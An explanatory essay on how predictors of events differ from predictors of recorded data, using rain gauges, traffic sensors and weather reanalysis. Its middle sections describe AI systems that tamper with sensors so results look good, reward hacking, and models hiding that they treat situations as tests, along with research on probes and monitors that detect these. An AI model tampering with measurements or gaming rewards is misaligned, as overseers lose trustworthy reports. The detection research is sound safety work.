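# When Predicting Events and Predicting Records Give Different Answers

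## What an event predictor and a record predictor each predict

A predictive model uses available information to give probabilities for something not yet seen. Weather-forecasting systems do this for rainfall and temperature. Large language models give a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Nearly all such models learn from records of the world, such as sensor readings, case notes and newspaper articles, and a record can differ from the event behind it. A model's output can therefore be read as an estimate of either what happens or what gets recorded. When records match events, the two estimates are the same, so it doesn't matter which one the model gives.

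Someone forecasting the weather and someone forecasting a rain gauge's log can give different answers and both be right. *A Temporal Gauge Quality Control Algorithm* (Martinaitis, Lincoln and colleagues, 2023) describes a storm that passed over a gauge on a highway bridge in the United States on 23 and 24 September 2020. Weather radar estimated 77 mm of rain there, but the gauge was clogged and recorded only 21 mm. The trapped water then dripped through the obstruction, so the gauge kept recording rain, on and off, for 148 hours after the storm had ended.

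### Two predictors, two formulas

Let W be the event (whether rain falls in a given hour), R the record (whether the gauge logs any), and X the context, meaning everything the model has to go on: the season, the radar picture, the gauge's own past readings. An event predictor is a model whose output is its estimate of what happens in the world. It outputs p(W | X). A record predictor is a model whose output is its estimate of what the data will say. It outputs

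p(R | X) = Σ_w p(R | w, X) · p(w | X)

The sum runs over every way the event could turn out. The second factor, p(w | X), is the event predictor's output. The first factor, p(R | w, X), describes the recording process, which covers everything between an event and the data about it: sensors, writers, clerks, collection and filtering.

Suppose the chance of rain in the next hour is 80%. If the gauge logs rain in every rainy hour and no dry ones, the first factor in the formula is always 1 or 0, and both predictors output 80%. Now suppose the gauge is clogged, so it logs rain in only 10% of rainy hours and, because of drips, in 30% of dry ones. The record predictor then outputs 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 14%. The event predictor still outputs 80%, because the clog doesn't affect the weather. A divergence is an input, like this one, on which the two predictors give different outputs.

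Faithful recording guarantees that the two predictors agree, but they can also agree when the recording is unfaithful. If the chance of rain is 25% and the gauge is the same clogged one, the record predictor outputs 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.3, which is also 25%. The predictors agree because the missed rain and the false rain cancel, even though the gauge records rain more often on dry days than on rainy ones. Agreement on a single input is therefore weak evidence that the recording process works.

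Records can also take values that no event takes, such as an empty field. One gauge in the Martinaitis study, probably because of a hardware or wiring fault, logged as much as 1,600 mm in an hour while radar showed between 3 and 18 mm. An event predictor should give 1,600 mm of rain in an hour a probability of practically zero, but a record predictor with that gauge's history in its context should give such a reading more than a negligible probability.

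### What training rewards

The training data contains contexts and records, so events appear in it only through their records. Training usually penalises a model by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the data that appeared. Average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies of records in each context. Wagner and Abend (2026) write in *Express Your Doubts* that, in the ideal case, such training completely recovers the distribution that generated the data. The record predictor therefore has the lowest average loss, and an event predictor has a higher loss wherever their predictions differ.

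How much extra depends on the faults. Suppose that 1% of contexts contain a sign that the instrument is faulty, and that in those contexts the faulty reading appears 95% of the time. An event predictor ignores the fault and gives that reading 1%, which is how often the weather alone would produce it. Its additional penalty in those contexts is

0.95 × log₂(0.95 / 0.01) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.99) ≈ 6.0 bits.

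That is a large penalty for a single prediction, but it averages 0.06 bits per record across all records, 99% of which come from contexts without a fault.

The event predictor's disadvantage depends as much on signs of the fault in the context as on the fault itself. If faults still occur 1% of the time but the context contains no sign of them, the record predictor can no longer identify the contexts with faults. It can only raise its probability for the odd reading from 1% to about 1.9% in every context, and the event predictor's disadvantage falls to a twelfth of what it was.

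| Faults in the training data | Extra cost of event prediction, bits per record |
|---|---|
| 1% of contexts, with a sign in the context | 0.06 |
| 1% of contexts, with no sign | 0.005 |
| 1 context in 100,000, with a sign | 0.00006 |
| None | 0 |

Training therefore penalises event prediction where faults are common and predictable. The penalty is slight where faults are rare or unpredictable, and zero where there are no faults.

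Real instruments have both sorts of fault. The gauge on the highway bridge had a second run of trouble in 2021, when its mounting proved unstable. Most of its false and missing readings fell between 13:00 and 03:00 UTC, when traffic was heavier. A model with the time of day in its context could learn that pattern. At another site, a firmware update caused a run of false readings of 5 to 160 mm an hour. Earlier readings may not have helped predict the first false value, but after a day of false values the next was easy to predict. Such faults are not rare. Martinaitis and colleagues rated 2.9% of gauges as probably malfunctioning when they looked back over seven days, and 4.4% over thirty.

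A few hundredths of a bit can be enough to change what a model learns, in at least one small system. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on sequences of two statements, each pairing a subject with an attribute, such as "the capital of France" with "Paris". Both attributes were correct in 99% of the sequences and random in the other 1%, so a wrong first attribute was a sign that the second would be unreliable too. They derive that, with very many possible attributes, using this sign reduces the model's prediction loss by the entropy of the true-or-false variable, which is 0.08 bits at 99% true.

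Within the first 1,000 training batches, the network memorised the correct attributes and, like an event predictor, gave them a probability near 1 even in sequences where the data was about to be wrong. After about 7,500 batches, it began to distinguish the false sequences internally and to lower the probability of the correct attribute in them, as a record predictor would. The same shift happened later in training when 99.9% of sequences were true, where it reduces the loss by about 0.01 bits, and did not happen when all of them were true. This fits the table well, though a one-layer network with 512 subjects is much simpler than a model of the whole internet, which has to use its capacity for many other regularities too.

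In large models, too, the average loss can look the same whichever of two habits the model is following. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked two families of openly released language models through training. In one test, the answers to the first few sums were 1, 2, 3 and the answer to the next was 8, so a model that continued the pattern instead of adding would get it wrong. On tests like this, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its training loss appeared stable. In another test, the models switched back and forth between favoring what sounds true and what is true. Sounding true is not quite the same as being likely to appear in a record, so these were not switches between record and event prediction. But they do show that you can't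 tell from a smooth loss curve what a model will output on inputs where two habits give different answers.

### The world and the camera

Nothing so far rules out that the two predictors learned the same things, and the best-known account of why they might have is in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from an earlier thought experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a model predicts what a security camera will show and a thief may have tampered with the camera. It then extends "camera" to mean any operation that maps the world to a distribution of data. For a language model, the camera is the whole procedure that produced the training text: events influence what people put on the internet, a program scrapes some of it, filters discard part of what was scraped, and software splits the rest into tokens.

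A good predictor of camera output, they argue, needs a model of the world and a model of the camera. It needs the camera because every observation arrives through it. It needs the rest of the world, including parts the camera never shows, because any of those parts may affect the camera later on. Hubinger and colleagues picture the predictor as a network of hidden states standing for aspects of the world, only some of which feed into the next observation. Given some observations, the predictor works backwards to the states most likely to have produced them, then forwards to the next observation. (A prompt is itself an observation on this account, so it amounts to "this record exists" and not to "this event happened". And if the model learns that its camera stopped at a certain date, it may have trouble predicting anything later.)

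In the record predictor's formula, p(w | X) is the model of the world and p(R | w, X) is the model of the camera. So a record predictor of this kind already contains everything an event predictor needs. The two can use all the same knowledge and differ only at the last step, where only the record predictor applies the camera model to its estimate of the world.

Hubinger and colleagues do not expect this picture of how a predictor could work to hold in full detail. They suppose that a model represents the immediate surroundings of a text's author in more detail than distant matters, since extra detail about the world brings diminishing returns in accuracy. A model could also work more crudely, learning that a certain gauge reads low after a storm and predicting its log tolerably well without representing rain at all. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides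 a baseline for this possibility, a predictor that conditions only on the last few tokens, with which a language model's predictions and internal states can be compared.

There is a theoretical reason to expect more than that. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) treats poker as a process with hidden states and argues that, to predict the next token properly, a model must carry information at least as strong as the probability distribution over those states. Experiments on small systems support this. According to the summary in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Shai and colleagues first showed in 2024 that a small transformer trained only to predict the next token contains a linear image of the beliefs an ideal observer would hold about the hidden process. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves the test closer to ordinary language by training a model on natural-looking text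 with a hidden eight-state variable behind it. Linear regression on the model's internal activity recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief about that variable.

Another result from Ravfogel and colleagues, on the pretrained model Llama 3 8B, comes closest to showing shared knowledge with a different output. A simple linear classifier, reading the model's middle and late layers, separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy. Yet when two false sentences came before a statement, the model gave the statement's correct ending about 4.5 times less probability than after two true ones. Pushing the internal activity along the direction that separates true from false tended to raise that probability again. The model evidently still had the information about which ending was correct, although its output had moved away from it. However, "truth" in this line of work means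 agreement with most of the training data, so the classifier may be detecting what is usually recorded rather than what happened, and the two rarely differ for the languages that famous people speak.

### Source and target distributions

Statisticians describe the gap between W and R using two terms that Wagner and Abend apply to language models. The source distribution is the one that generated the training data, and the target distribution is the one somebody wants to know about. A record predictor estimates the source. If the question concerns events, the target is the distribution of events, which an event predictor estimates. Even when the source is a biased or corrupted version of the target, one can still learn about the target from source data if one knows how the two are related, which in the gauge example means knowing about the clog.

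Wagner and Abend's running example is a biased coin. Suppose, using invented figures, that it has a 60% chance of heads and that people write down every head but only half of the tails. An event predictor outputs 60% for heads. A record predictor, which predicts the next written report, outputs 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Wagner and Abend point out that probabilities taken from text match the probabilities of events only when the text consists of faithful reports made in proportion to what happens, which they think is uncommon.

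Wagner and Abend also describe a third number, which is easily mistaken for evidence about the first two. A model meant to give the single best answer should say "heads" every time. Its output probability for heads is then near 100%, which is neither the frequency of heads nor the frequency of reports of heads. Chat models are further trained to give good answers, so their token probabilities may be of this kind. Overconfidence in a chat model therefore doesn't show that it is a record predictor. Wagner and Abend propose having the model state a probability in words or figures, so that the event's probability is the content of the answer. They acknowledge that the probabilities current models state are often poorly calibrated.

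In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose putting both predictors in one system and labeling each output. They would rewrite training text so that most of it takes the form "this author claimed x", with the source and date attached. Only direct measurements, proofs, program runs and hypotheses would take the form "x is true". Whenever an author claims x, the model must assign a probability to "x is true" as one possible explanation of the claim. A user could then ask about the claim or about the fact. The paper gives requirements for the rewriting but not a finished algorithm. The researchers also assume that the model will tend to favor facts as explanations because one fact can account for many claims, but they say this needs empirical testing. They concede that a network might hold beliefs that never appear in either form.

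### Three questions to put to a divergence

If a model's output on some input resembles that of only one of the two predictors, event or record, how much we can conclude depends on whether the two diverge in the training data, whether the event can be checked independently, and what other explanation remains.

The output we should expect from a model depends first on its training data. If a fault appeared there often, with signs that made it recognisable, log loss has pushed the model towards predicting the faulty record. Record-like output is then unsurprising, and it isn't evidence of what the model would do with a new kind of fault. If the fault never appeared, the two predictors had identical losses throughout training, and the model's output shows how it generalises. This second case is more informative but harder to find, because identifying it takes some knowledge of what the training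 data contained.

An independent check is evidence about an event that does not depend on the recording process being tested. Without one, the records may not reveal that they diverge from events. A log that shows rain 14% of the time fits a clogged gauge in wet weather and a perfect gauge in dry weather equally well. The simplest check on a rain gauge is to compare it with nearby gauges. *A guide to using three open-source quality control algorithms for rainfall data* (El Hachem, Seidel and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that flags a "faulty zero" when a station reports 0 mm over a period in which the median of nearby stations is above zero. However, nearby gauges can share a fault. Martinaitis and colleagues found that weather affected the readings of about 40% of gauges in winter, when snow and ice block them. Radar does not share this fault, but it has other errors. Of the zero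 readings that their comparison with radar flagged as false, 88% came from places where radar had shown at most 1.27 mm. Rain that light may evaporate before it reaches the ground, in which case the gauge was right.

Rival explanations for a forecast are hard to rule out. Suppose a model forecasts an 80% chance that the clogged gauge will log rain. It may be an event predictor, or a record predictor with no information about the clog. The obvious test is to mention the clog in the context and see whether the forecast drops towards 14%. A drop would be evidence for record prediction, although a model that had only learned to associate the word "clogged" with low numbers would also lower its forecast. If the forecast stays at 80%, the model may be predicting the weather, or it may never have learned how a clog affects a gauge. Its forecasts for other clogged gauges, with the fault described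 in different words, would help distinguish these explanations.

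## A tampered camera and the missing diamond

People notice a clogged rain gauge because its readings look odd, but footage from a camera that a thief has tampered with may look normal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses such a camera to describe a case where the record differs from what happened and nobody can tell by looking at the record.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and actuators, and people watch the room through a camera. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people, or to a model trained on people's judgements. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow,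 and one of these might end with the diamond gone but the camera still showing it, because a thief has tampered with the picture or left a fake on the pedestal.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a sequence of actions gives a thief a 90% chance of taking the diamond, and that a successful thief leaves the picture unchanged 95% of the time. An event predictor outputs a 10% chance that the diamond will still be there. A record predictor outputs the chance that the camera will show a diamond, which is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.95, or about 96%. The system in the example compares sequences only by their predicted footage, so it rates a safe diamond and a convincing picture of one as equally good.

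### Why camera footage cannot separate the two

Log loss on footage measures only how well a model predicts the footage, so two models that make the same predictions have the same loss, even if one also contains a correct estimate of where the diamond is.

Christiano and colleagues think a good predictor would contain such an estimate. They picture the predictor much as Hubinger and colleagues later did, as a network that infers what is happening in the vault and uses that to forecast the footage. If it forecasts a picture of a diamond because a thief will tamper with the camera, its inferences must include the tampering. They say that without this information, the predictor could not accurately forecast the footage once the picture no longer matches the room.

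One could extract the estimate by adding a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, but two different reporters would do equally well on these cases. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's estimate of the diamond's location into an answer, so it is an event predictor. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage, so it is a record predictor, and the record is the person's answer.

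In the training cases the person is always right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. But if the people labeling the data make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to this problem, describes one world in which the diamond is safe and another in which someone has stolen it and hacked the camera so that it appears safe. The observations are identical in both worlds, so the human simulator must give identical answers. One strategy that earned an honorable mention rewards reporters for being sensitive to what is actually happening in the world.

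More sensors would help, and Christiano and colleagues favor using many, but they expect that a sufficiently sophisticated plan could fool every sensor. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) supports this with ordinary data. It tested ways of detecting false data from sensors that monitor pedestrians in a city. Every detector that looked only for statistical irregularities did much worse when the false data agreed across the compromised sensors.

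*SciCheck* (2026) reports a similar failure with fabricated records of neural-network training. It measures detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random fabricated run above a random honest one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Detectors given only the submitted statistics reached at most 0.56, so the framework adds a spot-check.

### A benchmark with a known truth

A thought experiment can't show how often a record predictor contains an estimate of the event. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets in which each example describes a situation and includes several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome. They also had a label for whether the outcome occurred, but withheld it from the methods they were testing.

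Each dataset has a trusted set and an untrusted set. The trusted examples are simple, and their measurements are always correct. The untrusted set is broader and harder, and it includes "fake positives". Every measurement is positive in both real and fake positives, but the outcome occurred only in the "real positives".

Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, which made it a record predictor. They then tried to turn it into a classifier of the event without true labels from the untrusted set. They scored the classifier by its AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. A perfect event predictor would score 1, while a record predictor that predicted every measurement with certainty would give both kinds the same probability and score 0.5.

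The vault dataset recreates the diamond story in short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each take a few actions that may change the contents. The three measurements taken afterward are the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In a fake positive, the diamond is gone, but other changes make all three measurements look as if it were still there. The true label depends on whether a diamond object remains in the vault's list after the actions, so it is an independent check on the measurements.

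The training set has 5,000 trusted programs, half of them positive, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have only negative measurements and 15% have a mixture. So all three measurements indicate a diamond in 50% of these programs, but the diamond is there in only about 40%. Roger and colleagues made eight versions of the dataset, each omitting a random quarter of the harder actions. For testing, they raised the share of fake positives to 40%.

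The model was a good record predictor. On the untrusted programs it had an AUROC of 0.97 for individual measurements and 0.93 for whether all three would be positive. (An appendix gives almost the same two figures with the labels the other way round.)

The simplest ways of separating real from fake positives used the model's ordinary output. One was to train the model only on trusted programs and hope that it would learn about the diamond rather than the measurements. Another was to use the measurement predictor unchanged, in case it was less confident about the fakes.

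Other methods used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The best probe, which scored 0.93, learned to recognise programs whose measurements disagreed. Botched tampering often leaves contradictory readings, and the researchers hoped successful tampering would look similar inside the model. A "dirtiness" probe, which scored 0.91, learned to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fakes would differ most from the trusted examples. Another method removed from the internal activity whatever linearly indicated that all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on the trusted set. It did best when fakes were common relative to real positives.

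The last approach, exclusion fine-tuning, retrained the whole model but withheld the combined result for untrusted programs with only positive measurements. This was meant to let the link between signs of tampering and the combined prediction decay while the link from the diamond survived. It scored 0.89, but a simpler version without the part meant to cause this decay scored 0.90, so that mechanism probably doesn't explain the result.

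Roger and colleagues also trained models on the true labels to find out how well any method could hope to do. The paper is inconsistent about how close the best methods came to this ceiling on the vault dataset. They were not close according to the results section, but four methods came close according to the summary table, and in the discussion they almost matched it. The best probe scored 0.93, which means it puts a real and a fake positive in the wrong order about 7 times in 100.

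In practice, an overseer would also have to choose a cutoff without knowing any true labels. Roger and colleagues did this by assuming that the scores came from two overlapping bell curves, one for fakes and one for real positives. They aimed to let 5% of fakes through, but let through 3.8% with the inconsistency probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe.

### What the probes may have found

These scores don't establish that a probe found the model's estimate of where the diamond was. The test set leaves out programs in which the diamond is still there but a measurement would have been positive even if it were gone. On the remaining programs, a diamond detector and a tampering detector give much the same answers. The researchers accepted this because an overseer could use either one to stop rewarding tampering. But if a thief doctored the camera and then failed to open the case, an event predictor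 would predict that the diamond is there, while a tampering detector would raise the alarm.

The models may also have picked up on patterns in how the programs were written. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and common words in the programs, with random letters, the scores were quite similar. They took this as a hint that the models mostly relied on patterns unrelated to their knowledge of Python syntax. But the methods did about as well on programs built from actions absent from training, so they had learned more than the specific actions they were trained on.

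Results on the other three datasets were worse. The table gives the AUROC for predicting individual measurements and then for predicting whether all of them would be positive.

| Dataset | Training examples | Event | Measurements | AUROC for measurements | Separating real from fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | 25,000 | The diamond is still there | Shine, hardness, printed description | 0.97, 0.93 | Best probe 0.93 |
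| Generated stories | 3,825 | An AI in a story meets its profit target | Predicted findings of three audits | 0.92, 0.91 | Inconsistency probe best, but far from perfect |
| Text properties | 5,313 | A text meets a stated condition | Three features of an edited version | 0.84, 0.75 | Inconsistency probe better than the simplest methods, well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | A program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 tests | 0.77, 0.80 | No clear gain over the simplest methods |

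The stories are a weaker test of event prediction than the vault. They describe an AI's plans but not the results, so there is no outcome to check. The measurements are predictions by OpenAI's GPT-4 of what an auditor would find, and the "truth" is GPT-4's answer to whether the money would actually be in the account. The event and the record are therefore the same model's answers to different questions. Some methods scored below 0.5 on the stories, which means they tended to rank the fakes higher.

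Function correctness is the dataset closest to everyday practice, since developers often judge code by whether it passes its tests. In one example, a function is supposed to add two numbers but instead doubles the first, and its tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A record predictor should predict that this program passes, while an event predictor should predict that it is wrong. The trusted set contains only functions of up to four lines and excludes incorrect functions that pass some of their tests. The untrusted set contains longer functions.

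Roger and colleagues attribute the failure on this dataset mainly to the models they used, which had difficulty predicting test results and correctness at all. Disagreement between tests is also poor evidence of tampering, because honest mistakes cause it too. A third possibility matters more for the relation between the two predictors. A model could forecast each test by looking for errors in the lines that the test uses, without estimating whether the whole program is correct. A probe would then have no estimate of the event to find.

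A more recent result on cheating in general is more encouraging. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is earning a reward without doing the intended task, and presents probes that detect it. Those probes read a model that is itself cheating, whereas Roger and colleagues' models were not trained to tamper and only read examples that somebody else had constructed, which may have left less to detect.

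### Later attempts to read out the event

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) looked for an unreliable source that a model had learned to imitate, whereas Roger and colleagues looked for false measurements. They fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on questions about subjects such as arithmetic and the populations of cities. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and followed a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The models thus became record predictors for two sources, only one of which was reliable.

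Detectors learned what the models' internal activity looked like on easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions, all with new names. The best detector, which also used unlabeled examples from the test set, had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Llama and 0.94 on Mistral. Detectors that didn't use those examples did somewhat worse. Llama's averages on subjects other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

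Most tasks were easier in an earlier version of the data that used only "Alice" and "Bob", apparently because the detectors could respond to the name alone. Even with the new names, the best detector could recognise the unreliable source when that source happened to be right. On Llama, it scored 0.81 on questions where the two characters gave the same answer and 0.77 where they differed. On Mistral, the figures were 0.93 and 0.96. This means the detectors were not quite finding a belief about the answer. Their output helps in deciding whom to trust, but it does not show what actually happened.

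*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering the correct answer from quirky models 83 to 87% of the time, compared with 71 to 76% for a simple probe. But the method uses the correct answer to choose which internal features to strengthen, so it would not help with a vault that nobody can see into.

Reading a model's output is sometimes a better way to find what it leaves out than looking inside the model. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. The word was not in the training data, so each model had to infer it. One method, the logit lens, converts activity in the middle of the network into probabilities for words. Its top guess was the secret at least once in ten attempts for 35% of the models, and its top five guesses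 included the secret for 75%. Another language model that only read the hints succeeded for 95%. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that guessing from hints would work on a model that was actively hiding an objective. Still, a single word is about the simplest secret a model could have, and no method found it on nearly every attempt.

A model's probabilities can also change in response to tampering that the model doesn't report. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' answers while the models were still writing them. All 19 models assigned lower probabilities to the text after the change. Yet almost none reported interference, and when a model did remark on the oddity, it attributed it to something innocent, such as a typo. Lower probabilities are only a sign that the text has become harder to predict, though, which is far from an estimate that somebody has tampered with it.

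In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a target model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried much of the information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model had treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. That support matters because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require a description to be faithful or even readable.

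In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it was now concentrating on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had long aimed at a full account of how neural networks work. Part of the reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

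Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving workable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. In preliminary work, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe a new version of one tool that more reliably identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI systems, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Anthropic's team does not yet consider its own tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

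## Sensor outages in traffic and weather data

Sensors often fail without any tampering, and the failures end up in training data. METR-LA, a standard benchmark for traffic forecasting, contains speeds from highway detectors in Los Angeles County between March and June 2012. *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (2017), the paper that established it as a benchmark, selected 207 sensors and grouped their readings into five-minute windows. The documentation of Torch Spatiotemporal, a software library that includes the dataset, lists 34,272 time steps and 8.11% of values as missing. That makes about 575,000 missing readings out of 7.1 million.

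The data file stores a missing speed as zero, the same value it would store if traffic had stood still for five minutes. During an outage, an event predictor outputs its estimate of the traffic's actual speed, while a record predictor that has detected the outage outputs zero.

PEMS-BAY, a companion dataset from the San Francisco Bay Area, is missing only 0.003% of its values, according to *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data* (2019). *Graph Convolutional Networks for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Values* (2022) reports that the data provider had already filled most of the gaps by interpolation, so the low figure doesn't mean that the sensors were more reliable. A record predictor trained on PEMS-BAY would learn to predict some of the provider's estimates along with the readings.

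### Training without the zeros

Traffic forecasters commonly use a masked loss, which ignores the model's error wherever the recorded value is zero. *Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting* (2026), which holds that training must exclude these zeros, multiplies the error on each reading y by a weight:

m / mean(m), where m = 1 if y ≠ 0 and m = 0 if y = 0

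Dividing by the mean keeps the loss on the same scale however many readings are missing. If 8% are missing, each remaining reading is weighted by 1 / 0.92, or about 1.09.

Test scores can leave out the zeros too, as they do in *GAS-PFN* (2026). Correctly predicting an outage then doesn't improve a model's score, but predicting that an outage will continue produces a large error if the sensor recovers.

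Published comparisons of the same network trained with and without the mask are hard to find, but a simple example shows what to expect. Suppose traffic always moves at 60 mph, 8% of readings are false zeros, and nothing in the context helps predict an outage. A model trained on squared error should output the mean reading, 0.92 × 60 = 55.2 mph, which never occurs in the traffic or in the file. A model trained on absolute error should output the median, which is still 60 mph. A model that outputs a full distribution and is trained on log loss should put 92% probability on 60 mph and 8% on zero.

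A record predictor's complete output is the full distribution. The other two losses each reduce it to a single number, and the median happens to match the event because outages are rare.

Outages also tend to last. *Graph convolutional networks for traffic forecasting*, the published version of the 2022 paper, shows long runs of missing values in METR-LA. Suppose 95% of zeros are followed by another zero. For zeros to remain 8% of all readings, an outage must then begin after about 0.4% of normal readings. The outputs therefore depend heavily on the most recent reading.

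| Training loss | Last reading unknown | Last reading 60 | Last reading 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 55.2 mph | 59.7 mph | 3 mph |
| Absolute error | 60 mph | 60 mph | 0 mph |
| Log loss | 8% on zero | 0.4% on zero | 95% on zero |
| Any of these, with zeros masked | 60 mph | 60 mph | 60 mph |

After a zero reading, the model trained on absolute error outputs 0 mph without the mask and 60 mph with it. The data and the network are the same in both cases, so a line or two of training code determines whether the model behaves like a record predictor or an event predictor.

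### What the mask misses

A model trained with a masked loss predicts the speed given that the sensor recorded one. This is the same as predicting the event only if outages are independent of speed given the context. Suppose traffic moves at 60 mph half the time and 20 mph the other half, and sensors fail 2% of the time in fast traffic and 14% in slow traffic. The average speed is 40 mph, but a masked model trained on squared error outputs 41.3, because slow traffic is under-represented in the remaining readings. The effect can be much larger when a person decides whether to make an entry, as in medical records.

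The mask also discards real zeros, so a model may never learn from a complete standstill. It catches only one kind of fault, and *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) lists several others, including detectors that output a constant speed or read abnormally high. The mask keeps the readings from a detector stuck at 43 mph, so log loss or squared error rewards a model for predicting 43. The same model can therefore be an event predictor for dead sensors and a record predictor for stuck ones.

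Data preparation can make the mask ineffective. The METR-LA loader in PyTorch Geometric Temporal, another software library, rescales speeds using an average over all values. In the 60 mph example that average is 55.2, so a false zero becomes a large negative number, and a mask that excludes only exact zeros in the rescaled data will miss it. *Assessment of Spatio-Temporal Predictors in the Presence of Missing and Heterogeneous Data* (2023) filled METR-LA's gaps with the preceding observation. A model trained on targets filled this way learns to predict that the speed stays at its last recorded value during an outage.

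Nobody knows the true speed during a real outage, but researchers can test a model by hiding recorded speeds and comparing its reconstructions with them. *Geometry-Aware Operator Families for Structured Representation Learning* (2026) does this with both traffic datasets, leaving out the values that were already missing. However, it chooses which readings to hide without regard to speed, so this kind of test doesn't cover sensors that fail more often in slow traffic.

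### Weather models and reanalysis

Most machine-learned weather forecasters train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with observations. The most widely used, ERA5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), goes back to 1940. The physical model makes a short forecast, and ECMWF's software adjusts that forecast towards the observations, rejecting any observation that differs too much from it. The resulting grid has no gaps.

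A reanalysis is still a record, but it is made using a physical model and a good deal of error checking, so a dead thermometer doesn't leave a zero for a forecaster to learn. The forecaster can still learn the reconstruction's errors. For example, *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) points out that ERA5 has a known warm bias in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006.

A model trained on a reanalysis can inherit its errors, and scoring the model against the same reanalysis can hide them. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, required participants to train only on the ERA5 reanalysis and also scored them against it, while acknowledging that observations constrain some of its variables poorly, such as surface precipitation. In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026), three forecasting models had typical wind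 errors of 1.14 to 1.31 m/s against ERA5, much lower than their errors against 12 weather stations. Part of that difference arises because ERA5 describes the average over a grid square about 31 km wide, and the wind at one station in a fjord can differ from that average even if ERA5 is right.

### A recurring error over Ethiopia

Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, found a fault in ERA5 that comes close to a real test of whether a model predicts events or records. Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes two successive states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. The researchers compared its forecasts with ERA5 for 2014 to 2016, which were among its training years. On about 7% of days, ERA5's 06:00 UTC temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands were several degrees warmer than GraphCast's forecasts.

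The cause was late reports. A group of Ethiopian stations often miss the 06:00 report and send one at 09:00, when it is noon there and much hotter. ERA5's procedure for surface temperature can use a report from up to three hours away, but compares it with the physical model's forecast for 06:00. It rejects the report if the two differ by more than 7.5 °C, which they usually do. Occasionally the difference is a little smaller and the procedure accepts the noon temperature. Stations are sparse in the region, so the false warmth spreads over an area about 1,000 km across.

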